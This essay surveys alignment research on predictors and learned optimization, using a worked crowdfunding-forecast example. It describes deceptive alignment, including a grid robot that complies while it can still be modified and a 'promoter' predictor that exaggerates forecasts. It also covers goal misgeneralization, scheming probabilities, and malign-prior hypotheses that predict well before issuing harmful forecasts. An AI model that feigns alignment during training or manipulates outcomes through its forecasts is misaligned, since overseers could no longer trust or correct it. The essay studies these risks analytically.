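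Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce a model that pursues a proxy instead of the base objective. People dislike pain, which is easy to detect. If evolution had made them care only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A model that pursues a proxy can avoid this kind of reasoning. The argument is weaker for a predictor, because its base objective, matching the next outcome, is already short and immediate.

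"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as the most worrying kind of pseudo-alignment. The model understands the base objective and pursues it only to keep training from changing the model, which would defeat its real goal. For this to happen, the model's goal must extend beyond the next parameter update, and the model must know roughly what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

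They give a small example in which a robot on a grid can go to corner A, which training rewards, or corner B, which its goal is to reach as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and training can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal with A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the rest, it reaches B three times. Once a model follows this strategy without mistakes, its goal has almost no effect on its training outputs, so gradient descent has little tendency to change that goal in either direction.

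### Four predictors with the same record

Suppose the crowdfunding site published no forecasts for its past campaigns, and 65 per cent of those of a certain kind succeeded. If the site publishes a forecast p for a new campaign of this kind, its chance of success is 0.56 + 0.2p, as before. Donors who see no forecast therefore act as they would if the site had published a forecast of 45 per cent. Training on these records could produce any of four predictors, all of which forecast 0.65 for every past campaign of this kind.

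Two of them are the truthful reporter and the score maximizer. A third ignores the effect of its own predictions and keeps predicting 0.65. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call such a predictor consequence-blind in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. The fourth, which we call the promoter, wants campaigns to succeed. It predicted well in training so that the site would use it, which makes it deceptively aligned.

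| Predictor | Past campaigns | Published forecast | Chance after publication | Expected score | Honest where it has no influence? | Misreports as the theorems predict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7900 | Yes | No |
| Score maximizer | 0.65 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.7927 | Yes | Yes |
| Consequence-blind | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.7845 | Yes | No |
| Promoter | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.7600 | Only as a means | No, it exaggerates further |

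Of the four, only the score maximizer bears out both conclusions drawn from the theorems, honesty without influence and manipulation with it.

The conclusion about manipulation doesn't hold for the truthful reporter or the consequence-blind predictor. The consequence-blind predictor isn't trying to influence anyone, but its published forecast is still four percentage points too low, nearly as large an error as the score maximizer's, which is 5.3 points too high.

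The conclusion about honesty does not hold for the promoter. Suppose the site requests a forecast that nobody will read until the campaign is over. A score maximizer would report its belief, because that maximizes its expected score. The scoring rule no longer gives the promoter any incentive to do so, though it might still be accurate because it cannot distinguish the request from a training case or because it wants to protect its reputation.

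The promoter does manipulate, but the theorems predict its behavior badly. In a weaker campaign, where the chance of success after a forecast p is 0.24 + 0.2p, the truthful forecast is 0.30. The score maximizer announces 0.233, because a lower forecast makes the campaign more likely to fail and its result easier to predict. The promoter again announces 1. Someone relying on the theorems would therefore expect a forecast that is too low, when the promoter's is too high.

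### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have produced this kind of divergence on purpose, mostly in simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, but in the tests the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

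Researchers made the end wall permeable to test what the agent had learned to seek. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and in tests on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards.

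In another test, which gave no positional clue, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials (not counting those in which the red line blocked the way). Nothing in the training data indicated whether the goal was defined by color or shape, so the choice came from the network's inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

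In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a model misgeneralizes its goal if it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but its behavior fits some other task. The model need not contain a search procedure or represent a goal. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten sample dialogues. In each, the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. When the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving an answer.

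They also describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot, even though it could observe its negative rewards the whole time. It did far worse than a random policy.

One of their examples is closer to the predictor's situation. An agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer there are. While the agent is clumsy, chopping faster is always better, so training pushes it to chop faster. Then it becomes good enough to clear the forest, and its reward falls to nearly zero for a long time before it learns restraint. The agent's own competence changed its circumstances. The same happens to a crowdfunding predictor that does well in training, because its good record is the reason the site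 begins to publish its forecasts.

These experiments show that a correct reward can leave a model's goal undetermined. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens, and Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to fail. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end generalized correctly when it kept learning in the new levels, where it received no information about rewards. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure with a simpler remedy, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

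### The calculation that gains nothing

If several predictors fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one training produces. Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect an oracle trained only on historical data to be a truthful reporter rather than a score maximizer. Both need to estimate the probability of each outcome. The truthful reporter simply reports that estimate, while the score maximizer must also calculate which report will score best. On past data, this calculation always returns the original estimate because the scoring rule is proper, so it makes the model more complicated without improving its performance in training.

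The argument gives a real reason to doubt that training produces score maximizers, but it doesn't clearly favor the truthful reporter. Once a forecast influences the outcome, the chance of the outcome depends on the forecast, so the truthful reporter has to solve p = 0.56 + 0.2p. Training on the records didn't reward that ability either. By the same standard, the consequence-blind predictor is simpler than both the score maximizer and the truthful reporter.

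Hudson and Treutlein nevertheless think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely. Counterfactual oracles, which forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, are an attempt to produce it deliberately. Consequence-blindness might be rare by default because a good predictor of human affairs learns that published forecasts influence donors, just as advertisements do. It would need an unusual gap in its knowledge to leave out the influence of its own forecasts.

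They describe a predictor with such a gap. It knows that the site publishes forecasts from some system, but doesn't realize that it is that system. To predict what donors will do, it first predicts what the system will announce, which requires predicting what a copy of the system would expect, and so on. In the crowdfunding example, a first guess of 0.65 leads to 0.69, then 0.698, then 0.6996, approaching the truthful answer of 0.70. In the bank example, the same procedure would end at 0.1 if the first guess were below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it were above. The predictor's arbitrary first guess could therefore determine whether there was a run, even though the predictor would not be steering the bank toward either outcome.

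Consequence-blindness is a stronger property than myopia. A myopic predictor ignores a forecast's effect on later forecasts, but it may still exploit the forecast's effect on the outcome it predicts, as the score maximizer in the table does. A non-myopic predictor that pursued the highest total score over its lifetime could raise that score by attracting a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that pursued the lowest total loss could limit its loss by stopping people from asking questions. The two aims are equivalent on any fixed set of questions, so training on a fixed set cannot distinguish them.

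Even for a single question, we can't tell from the records whether a predictor tries to maximize its expected score when it makes the forecast or cares how the forecast turns out, because no past campaign gave it a chance to influence the outcome afterward. Suppose the site's model announces 0.767 and is later asked to write the campaign's newsletter. If it cares how the forecast turns out, it has a reason to make the newsletter persuasive.

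Hudson and Treutlein think it is plausible that training on recorded data produces myopic predictors by default. But they note that no gradient pushes toward myopia, and that developers had no way to guarantee or test for it when the paper was written.

### Is prediction an easy goal to instill?

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about large language models. They consider prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive. Hudson and Treutlein are co-authors, so this is not an independent opinion.

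Their argument starts with nine things that a language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimizes its loss, a deceptive agent that seeks power, and a plain predictive model of the world. They discard four because they doubt that those could predict well enough to reach human-level ability. The collection of heuristics is one of the four, because they think predicting people must require some optimization. This step is open to dispute, since a very large collection of heuristics might include many small searches without adding up to an agent.

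They then compare the remaining candidates by complexity, building on Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger thinks nobody understands inductive biases well, so he works through two scenarios. With high path dependence, the result of training depends heavily on the order in which the model learns things. The model picks up rough proxy goals early, and if it comes to understand the training objective before its goals match it, deception becomes a good strategy. With low path dependence, the order matters little and training tends toward the simplest model that performs well. A deceptive model can then have an advantage, because it can hold a very simple long-term goal and work out at run time what its trainers want to see.

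Both scenarios require that the intended goal be hard to learn. "Satisfy human preferences" is hard to specify even given complete information about the world, because the model must still identify which facts constitute those preferences. "Predict the next token" is easy to specify by comparison. Nearly all the difficulty lies in modeling the world, which a deceptive model must also do, so a deceptive goal has little or no advantage in simplicity.

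Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues use "camera" for the process in the world that a model takes to be producing its data. A crowdfunding predictor might take its camera to be the site's database, or real success, or the database as it would be if nobody had published any forecasts. The past records fit all of these, but the model still has to generalize in some way. They worry that a deceptive model could avoid committing to one camera by inferring at run time whichever one served its purpose. But it would also need a camera of its own to track whether its goal was coming about. They conclude that the comparison between a deceptive model and an ordinary predictor depends on whose camera is simpler, and they suggest collecting data as straightforwardly as possible.

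A score maximizer's forecast also depends on what counts as its camera. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues assume that a loss-minimizing agent is in training, so they take its camera to be the contents of the training set. If such an agent knows that its training set contains only campaigns without published forecasts, it will say 0.65 for a live campaign. It gives the same forecast as the consequence-blind predictor while optimizing its training loss as literally as possible.

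They offer two further reasons for optimism. Knowing about its own situation helps a model predict text only a little, so it may acquire that knowledge late. And the training objective concerns only the next token, so a model gains nothing directly from long-term goals, which deception requires. But they acknowledge that understanding how people collected its data will help a model predict that data slightly better. They also acknowledge that a good model of human writers must represent long-term planning, which gradient descent could later adapt for another purpose.

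They consider that more likely once developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model based on human judgments of its answers. The model might remain a predictor but predict only a narrower range of text, for example that of a helpful assistant. Or training might keep the planning and discard the rest of the prediction, because the model no longer needs it to earn the reward. They call the first possibility plausible but uncertain. The argument from the simplicity of prediction therefore applies only partly to models trained this way.

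### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting deceptive models is that there are many possible kinds. Like the promoter, a predictor that wanted campaigns to fail, or the site to buy more computers, or almost anything else that takes time, would have a reason to predict well during training, whereas telling the truth is only one goal. Carlsmith states a strict version of the argument, in which schemers outnumber the alternatives and are therefore more likely, other things equal. He relies more on a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

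In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that fit the 992 examples perfectly has about 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to other problems. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalize.

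Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on other data, and found networks that fit the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new cases. Ordinary training avoids such networks even though they closely surround the one it finds, which scored 98.5 per cent on new cases.

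Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. They add that the counting argument treats a goal as a separate component that training could set to anything. They think goals are better understood as descriptions of behavior, and that even an explicit internal objective need not govern what a system does.

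Their example is a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice suit. However many plans it compares, they expect it to find ones that exploit quirks in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the administration.

The criticism defeats the strict argument if that argument counts functions and treats them all as equally likely. Its defenders say they never meant this. In the comments on the essay, several of them argue that possibilities should be weighted by simplicity, or by how many parameter settings produce each one. Simple functions correspond to more settings, which is why networks generalize. They claim that most of the weight still falls on goals nobody intended. Another commenter replies that the argument then depends entirely on the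 weights and not on counting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a later post on the dispute, defines a counting argument as the claim that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then *absent any strong reason to expect Ys*, an X is more likely. The dispute then depends on whether the inductive bias of training is such a reason.

The evidence about overfitting gives good grounds to expect the crowdfunding predictor to make accurate forecasts for new campaigns that resemble the old ones. It can't distinguish between the four predictors in the table, because all four forecast such campaigns accurately and differ only on published forecasts, which the records don't contain. Belrose and Pope cite findings that training performance predicts performance on fairly different test sets, but no test set made of fixed outcomes can separate the four.

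Some of their evidence about inductive bias is more directly relevant to the choice. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle sign that training is over. In the table, learning that the site will publish the forecast doesn't change the consequence-blind predictor's answer, but it changes the truthful reporter's by 5 points, the score maximizer's by about 12 and the promoter's by 35. If this bias applies here, it counts most heavily against the promoter. It also counts somewhat against the score maximizer, as does the argument about the unnecessary calculation.

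This reassurance is weaker for a model that understands its situation. As one reply to Belrose and Pope points out, almost any long-term goal fits such a model's training data perfectly, because good predictions serve them all. The CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme in this way, and the same reply grants that counting goals provides negligible evidence about models that can't.

Published estimates of the probability of scheming differ widely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that it emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith gives about 25 per cent, but for a more specific case, in which the model is coherently goal-directed, is somewhat more capable than humans, is aware of its situation, and has had both predictive training and reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. Neither estimate is for a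 model trained only to predict recorded outcomes, which lacks several of the features Carlsmith assumes.

Another commenter cites the CoinRun remedy, training on levels with randomly placed coins, against the counting argument. A vast number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels, but the agents learned to go for the coin. The equivalent for a crowdfunding predictor would be to include some published forecasts in its training. But the extra CoinRun levels rewarded the goal the designers intended, whereas on published forecasts the score maximizer does slightly better than the truthful reporter. Any small pressure from the extra data would therefore favor exaggeration.

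## Optimizing subsystems inside a predictor

Each of the four predictors in the table behaves as a single system, with one aim or none, but a large network might be less unified. Some of its parts could make their own forecasts, and training could strengthen parts whose forecasts steer the outcome, even if the network as a whole has no aim and is not a mesa-optimizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, lists a similar danger, which is that an agent may unintentionally create further optimizers as subroutines while optimizing.

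### Forecasters that compete for influence

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. Its characters, including an intern, a mathematician and an economist, disagree about what the machine will do. The economist compares its learning to a prediction market, in which traders who bet successfully have more money for later bets. On this view, the machine contains many forecasting strategies, and learning gives more influence to those that improved the overall prediction.

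Such a market can pay traders for causing surprises. Suppose a trader who changes the market's forecast from m to b earns the logarithmic score of b minus that of m. If the market correctly gives a campaign a 70 per cent chance of success, nobody can expect to earn anything by changing the forecast. But a trader who could secretly lower the chance to 30 per cent, say by spreading a rumor about the organizers, and then move the forecast to 30 per cent would expect to earn 0.34. The payment is largest when the outcome is far from what everyone else expects.

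Profiting this way is much harder for a strategy inside a predictor, because it cannot spread rumors. It can influence the world only through the published forecast, so the same number that affects the outcome also gets scored. Demski has said that he doesn't particularly trust his own reasoning on this point, and that he meant the story's ending partly to suggest that none of the characters had got it right.

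The argument applies to a real predictor only if the predictor contains parts distinct enough to make different forecasts, and learning rewards each part for its own accuracy. A part must also keep its influence from one forecast to the next. The most demanding condition is that a part has enough influence to move the outcome a long way toward its own forecast.

### An exaggerating part

Suppose the crowdfunding site's predictor contains two equally weighted parts. One always forecasts 0.70 for a certain kind of campaign and the other 0.90. The site publishes the average, 0.80, which makes the true chance 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.72. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected scores are

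0.72 ln 0.70 + 0.28 ln 0.30 = −0.594 for the first part, and

0.72 ln 0.90 + 0.28 ln 0.10 = −0.721 for the second.

The exaggerating part does worse by 0.127 per round. If the predictor updates its weights by Bayes' rule, it multiplies each part's weight by the probability that the part gave to the actual outcome, so the exaggerating part tends to lose weight. At the average rate, its share falls below 1 per cent after about 32 campaigns, though individual runs vary a lot by chance.

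The exaggerating part gains weight only if the campaign's true chance is above about 0.814. That can't happen here, because even when the exaggerating part has all the weight and the published forecast is 0.90, the chance is only 0.74. For the exaggerating part to gain weight starting from equal weights, with the honest forecast still at 0.70, each extra point in the published forecast would have to add 1.14 points to the campaign's chance, nearly six times as much as it does.

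Under the quadratic rule, the part whose forecast is closer to the true chance scores better on average. The exaggerating part therefore beats its rival only if it moves the true chance more than halfway from the rival's forecast to its own. Even then, it would lose to a part that anticipated this effect and forecast the resulting chance.

Gradient descent may adjust the parts' weights to improve the combined forecast rather than treat the parts as competitors. In this example, it would also reduce the exaggerating part's weight, since 0.80 is too high. But if the other part forecast 0.60, giving the exaggerating part a weight of one third would make the published forecast exactly 0.70. An accurate network can therefore retain a part that always exaggerates because it offsets another part's understatement, even though it steers nothing.

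The bank case is different. Suppose one part of the newspaper's predictor always gives a 10 per cent chance of a run and the other always gives 90. Both forecasts are fixed points. Whichever part is closer to the true chance gains weight, which moves the published forecast, and with it the true chance, closer to that part's forecast. The trend leads to a run if the 90 per cent part starts with more than about 52 per cent of the weight, and to safety if it starts with less.

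Each part always gives the same forecast, and neither has a goal or a model of depositors. Weighting the parts by past accuracy can still push the bank toward a run if the predictor makes many forecasts about the same bank and depositors react to each one. Early luck could decide whether the run happens. A predictor without goals can influence the world this way, but the scoring-rule theorems don't describe it, because nothing in the predictor compares the scores it would get with and without a run.

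### When every trader is small

In the cases above, each part's forecast stays the same. Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a simplified prediction market where each part is a trader that maximizes its own score. Trader n has a share w_n of the total weight and reports p_n. The market's forecast is the weighted average of the reports, and it influences the outcome as before. Each trader then receives a strictly proper score for its own report.

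For a yes-or-no event, the condition for the best report becomes

p_n − f(p̂) = w_n f′(p̂) g(p_n)/g′(p_n),

where p̂ is the market's forecast. This is the score maximizer's condition from the campaign example, with the trader's weight as an extra factor. A trader with 1 per cent of the weight bears the full cost of its own inaccuracy but has only 1 per cent of the influence on the outcome, so exaggeration hardly pays. When all the weights are small, the market's forecast must therefore lie close to a fixed point.

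For the crowdfunding campaign under the quadratic rule, with traders of equal weight, the condition gives these results:

| Traders | Published forecast | True chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7667 | 0.7133 | 0.0533 |
| 2 | 0.7286 | 0.7057 | 0.0229 |
| 10 | 0.7051 | 0.7010 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.7005 | 0.7001 | 0.0004 |

The result requires every trader to be small. Suppose one trader has 90 per cent of the weight and many tiny traders share the rest. The large trader reports 0.757, the tiny traders report the true chance of 0.710, and the market publishes 0.752. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a reader would then do better to follow the tiny traders than the market. But if everyone did this, the tiny traders' reports would start to influence the outcome too.

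It isn't clear how far this applies to a neural network. The theorem describes a single round at equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing only its own report. Oesterheld and colleagues don't examine whether such an equilibrium exists in general. They assume all traders know how forecasts affect outcomes, and they leave repeated forecasting as an open problem. A hundred traders who coordinated their reports would behave like one large trader. If gradient descent adjusts all the parts of a network to improve one shared loss, the parts may have no separate scores to compete over.

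Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a game between two modules of a predictor, one that makes the prediction and one that updates the predictor's beliefs. The prediction module chooses p to score well given the current belief q, while the belief module chooses q to match f(p). At equilibrium, p = q = f(p), so the predictor reports a fixed point. But if the prediction module moves first and accounts for the belief module's response, it maximizes S(p, f(p)), and the crowdfunding forecast is again 0.767. The modules have the same objectives in both versions, but in the first the prediction module takes the belief as given, and in the second it takes into account how its prediction changes the belief.

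### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a very general predictor may give weight to hypotheses that contain agents with their own aims. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) presents a fuller version of his argument. The Solomonoff prior is an idealized prediction method that gives every possible computer program a weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. It discards programs that don't reproduce the data so far and predicts using the rest. It ignores how long a program takes to run.

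Xu asks which short programs would predict what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and their surroundings. Another might simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. This second program could be shorter than the first, because the starting conditions of a universe may be simpler than a description of one room. A third might simulate an even simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

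Those inhabitants could work out that the physics of their universe is simple, and that predictors elsewhere therefore give weight to programs like the one that runs it. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could produce accurate predictions until the predictor gave their program a high weight, and then produce a false one just before someone used it to make an important decision.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later turns harmful need not be longer than one that simply predicts well, because it doesn't have to specify the switch. It only has to specify a universe where agents evolve, and those agents choose the strategy themselves. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to describe such a universe, while any important decision involves at least a million bytes of information about our own situation. He acknowledges that these estimates are very rough.

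The agents would face serious practical difficulties. They can't observe which features of their universe the program reads out as its prediction. Xu suggests they could calculate which readouts would be simplest to specify and send their message through many of these at once. The simulations would also take a lot of computation. Agents with different aims might cancel each other out, although he thinks one simple universe could dominate any given decision.

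In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than he had before. The Solomonoff prior does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer, so it takes many bits to specify that its data come from some thinking machine's sensors rather than from inside a star. A hypothesis about agents who simulate decision makers accounts for much of that information without extra bits.

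But Wyeth also lists what the argument requires. The other universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly quickly. That life must care a great deal about influencing other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. The predictor must be able to reason about all this. He thinks that even such a universe would have no drastic advantage over other hypotheses at the start and would lose weight over time. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

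In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty. No computer program can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, so agents inside a program can't strictly use it or simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where people rely on it.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, a reader proposes a computable version, limited to programs below a certain length and running time. Its total prediction error exceeds that of any predictor in the set by at most an amount that depends on the length of that predictor's program. Another commenter replies that this bound doesn't rule out a hypothesis with goals, which can predict well almost all the time and make its errors on the occasions that matter.

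The two-part example shows how many false forecasts such a bound can allow. Suppose a hypothesis is about 20 bits shorter than an honest rival, and so has a million times its weight, and both have predicted equally well so far. The shorter hypothesis could then forecast 0.90 for about 135 campaigns, on average, before its weight fell to the honest rival's level, and in the bank's case one false forecast might be enough.

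Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a trained network doesn't weigh every program, and it makes each forecast with far too little computation to simulate a universe in which life evolves. The speed prior, a proposed remedy for the idealized case, likewise penalizes programs that run for a long time. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's reply that a fast program may still search for and run other programs that are not themselves optimized for speed. One reviewer of Xu's post argues that the danger doesn't depend on the details of the Solomonoff prior and requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses framed in terms of the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators.

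A network could in principle reason about simulators without simulating anything, as people do. But that is a very specific kind of reasoning, and it doesn't help a crowdfunding predictor forecast better. If this did happen, the agents would choose forecasts to serve their own ends, as the promoter does. For present systems, this seems a much weaker reason for concern than the possibility that training gives the predictor a goal directly.

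### What researchers have found inside networks

Both arguments assume that a network can contain internal procedures as well as stored responses. Researchers have found procedures roughly like these, mostly in small models and games.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a numerical relationship and asked the model to apply it to a new case. Von Oswald and colleagues first worked out by hand a set of weights that let one simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They then trained models on the task, and the learned weights closely matched this construction. A second paper from the same group that year reported similar procedures in transformers trained to predict sequences and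 called them mesa-optimization.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the search program that normally runs alongside it. When they altered the network's internal activity on the squares of important future moves, its choice of the current move worsened unusually sharply. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on this activity to predict the best move two turns ahead. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where the network identified a single best line of play.

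An agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, gives more direct evidence that such plans control behavior. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied this agent, which was not programmed to plan. Its network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. The researchers used probes for each square of the board to read where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes. The plans improved as the network ran for longer, and when the researchers wrote a different plan into its internal activity, the agent tended to follow it. The procedure resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced parts of this mechanism in a similar network, including connections that extend a plan step by step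 and others that prune it when it runs into an obstacle.

Researchers have also found some evidence of planning in a large language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line of one couplet, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

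### Searching without a goal about the world

The procedure in von Oswald's models searches for a numerical relationship that fits the examples in the prompt. The result affects the model's answer, but the procedure doesn't rank answers by the effects they would have. A system that reports truthfully could run the same kind of search.

The Sokoban agent comes closer to having a goal, because it represents what its moves will do to the boxes and chooses moves accordingly. But that goal is about a small board, where training rewarded the agent for moving boxes. A forecaster trained on recorded outcomes has not been trained to change the events it forecasts. The language model plans the line it is about to write, and it could do so without having a goal about how readers respond.

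A predictor with a goal about the world, in the sense that matters here, would have to represent how different forecasts change the outcome, rank the forecasts by those changes, and report the highest-ranked one. Researchers could look for this by giving a predictor the same campaign with different information about how strongly donors react to published forecasts. A change in its forecast wouldn't be enough evidence, because a truthful predictor's forecast would also change as the fixed point moved. Researchers would need to find out whether the network internally compares several possible forecasts, and whether altering its estimate of one forecast's effects changes which forecast it reports.

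## The claim that reward is not the optimization target

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this description misleads people about trained models. Rewards change a model in ways that tend to bring in more reward, but he thought this would generally not make reward the model's main aim. He wrote that he had made the same mistake, even after a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning.

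### What a reward does to a model

In policy-gradient training, the program uses each reward only to calculate a small change to the network's parameters.

Turner illustrates this with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person thinks that the evening will be fun, that the shop is nearby, and that a slice within reach is for eating. None of these thoughts is about reward. The taste releases reward in the brain, and the brain's learning process makes the same thoughts more likely next time. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and after enough repetitions the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. So the effect of a reward depends on what the learner was computing when the reward arrived.

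He then replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", to remove the suggestion of pleasure. Suppose a trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's computations for recognizing and carrying trash. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history has given it a reason to want that. It also has a reason to refuse, because it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash alone.

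Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a diner would rather receive the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without receiving the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can satisfy it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it. This makes it looser than the definition of a mesa-optimizer in "Risks from Learned Optimization", which requires a search inside the model.

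His pizza example is not clear-cut, because he guesses in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would take the pleasure without the pizza, though he doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal. He also thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for it. He denies only that reward will be their primary motive, and he describes the model behind this as weakly held.

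### Why success in training settles so little

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement-learning algorithm will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state. If a distant state carries a huge reward, its value spreads backward through the table, one neighboring state at a time, until it reaches the agent's current state. The agent would then cross the world to take a drug if the drug were rewarding enough.

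Turner replies that real agents don't meet the conditions of these theorems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody builds general agents to explore that way. Similarly, the theorems about scoring rules establish which report is best, but not which report a trained model will give.

A second argument is that training keeps models that get high reward, so it should end with models that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as the color of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

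This is close to the point of "Risks from Learned Optimization", as Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote that paper, said in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner replied that their paper still calls the reward an objective, the "base objective". He thinks a reward function is better understood as a schedule of updates and doesn't express a goal. As van Merwijk said, the disagreement is partly about words. But if a reward function expresses no goal, the question of whether a model has faithfully learned its training objective is badly posed until someone specifies what the model would have to care about.

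Turner added a note on 18 September 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Developers have often used PPO on language models. A model-free method learns which actions to favor without predicting their consequences, whereas a model-based method plans using a model of how the environment responds. Turner expects to reach similar conclusions about many model-based systems, and suggests that the important factor is how much of the computation is search at run time.

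### From reward to loss

Turner says that a similar lesson applies to loss. In one respect it applies even more plainly, because a predictor trained on recorded campaigns never receives its loss as an input. Each update changes the network's computations about features of the campaigns, such as the size of the target and the record of the organizers. The predictor also can't stumble on anything like the robot's button, since no forecast of a finished campaign affects how the computer calculates the loss. In the comments on TurnTrout's *Four usages of loss in AI*, a researcher at the alignment research organization ARC makes the same point about imitation training, writing that gradient descent will not select models for interfering physically with their loss.

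The analogy is also weaker for predictors. Putting trash in a can and having someone press a button are obviously different events, but a predictor's task is to be accurate, which is almost the same as what its score measures. Turner himself distinguishes two things people might mean by saying that an agent wants to minimize its loss. It might want a low number in the register where the computer stores the loss, or it might want its predictions to match the labels in the data, weighing different errors against each other as the loss function does.

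An agent of the second kind is the score maximizer that the theorems describe. It doesn't need to know that a computer is calculating anything. For the published crowdfunding forecast, it would announce 0.767, because that number gives the best expected match between forecast and outcome under the quadratic rule.

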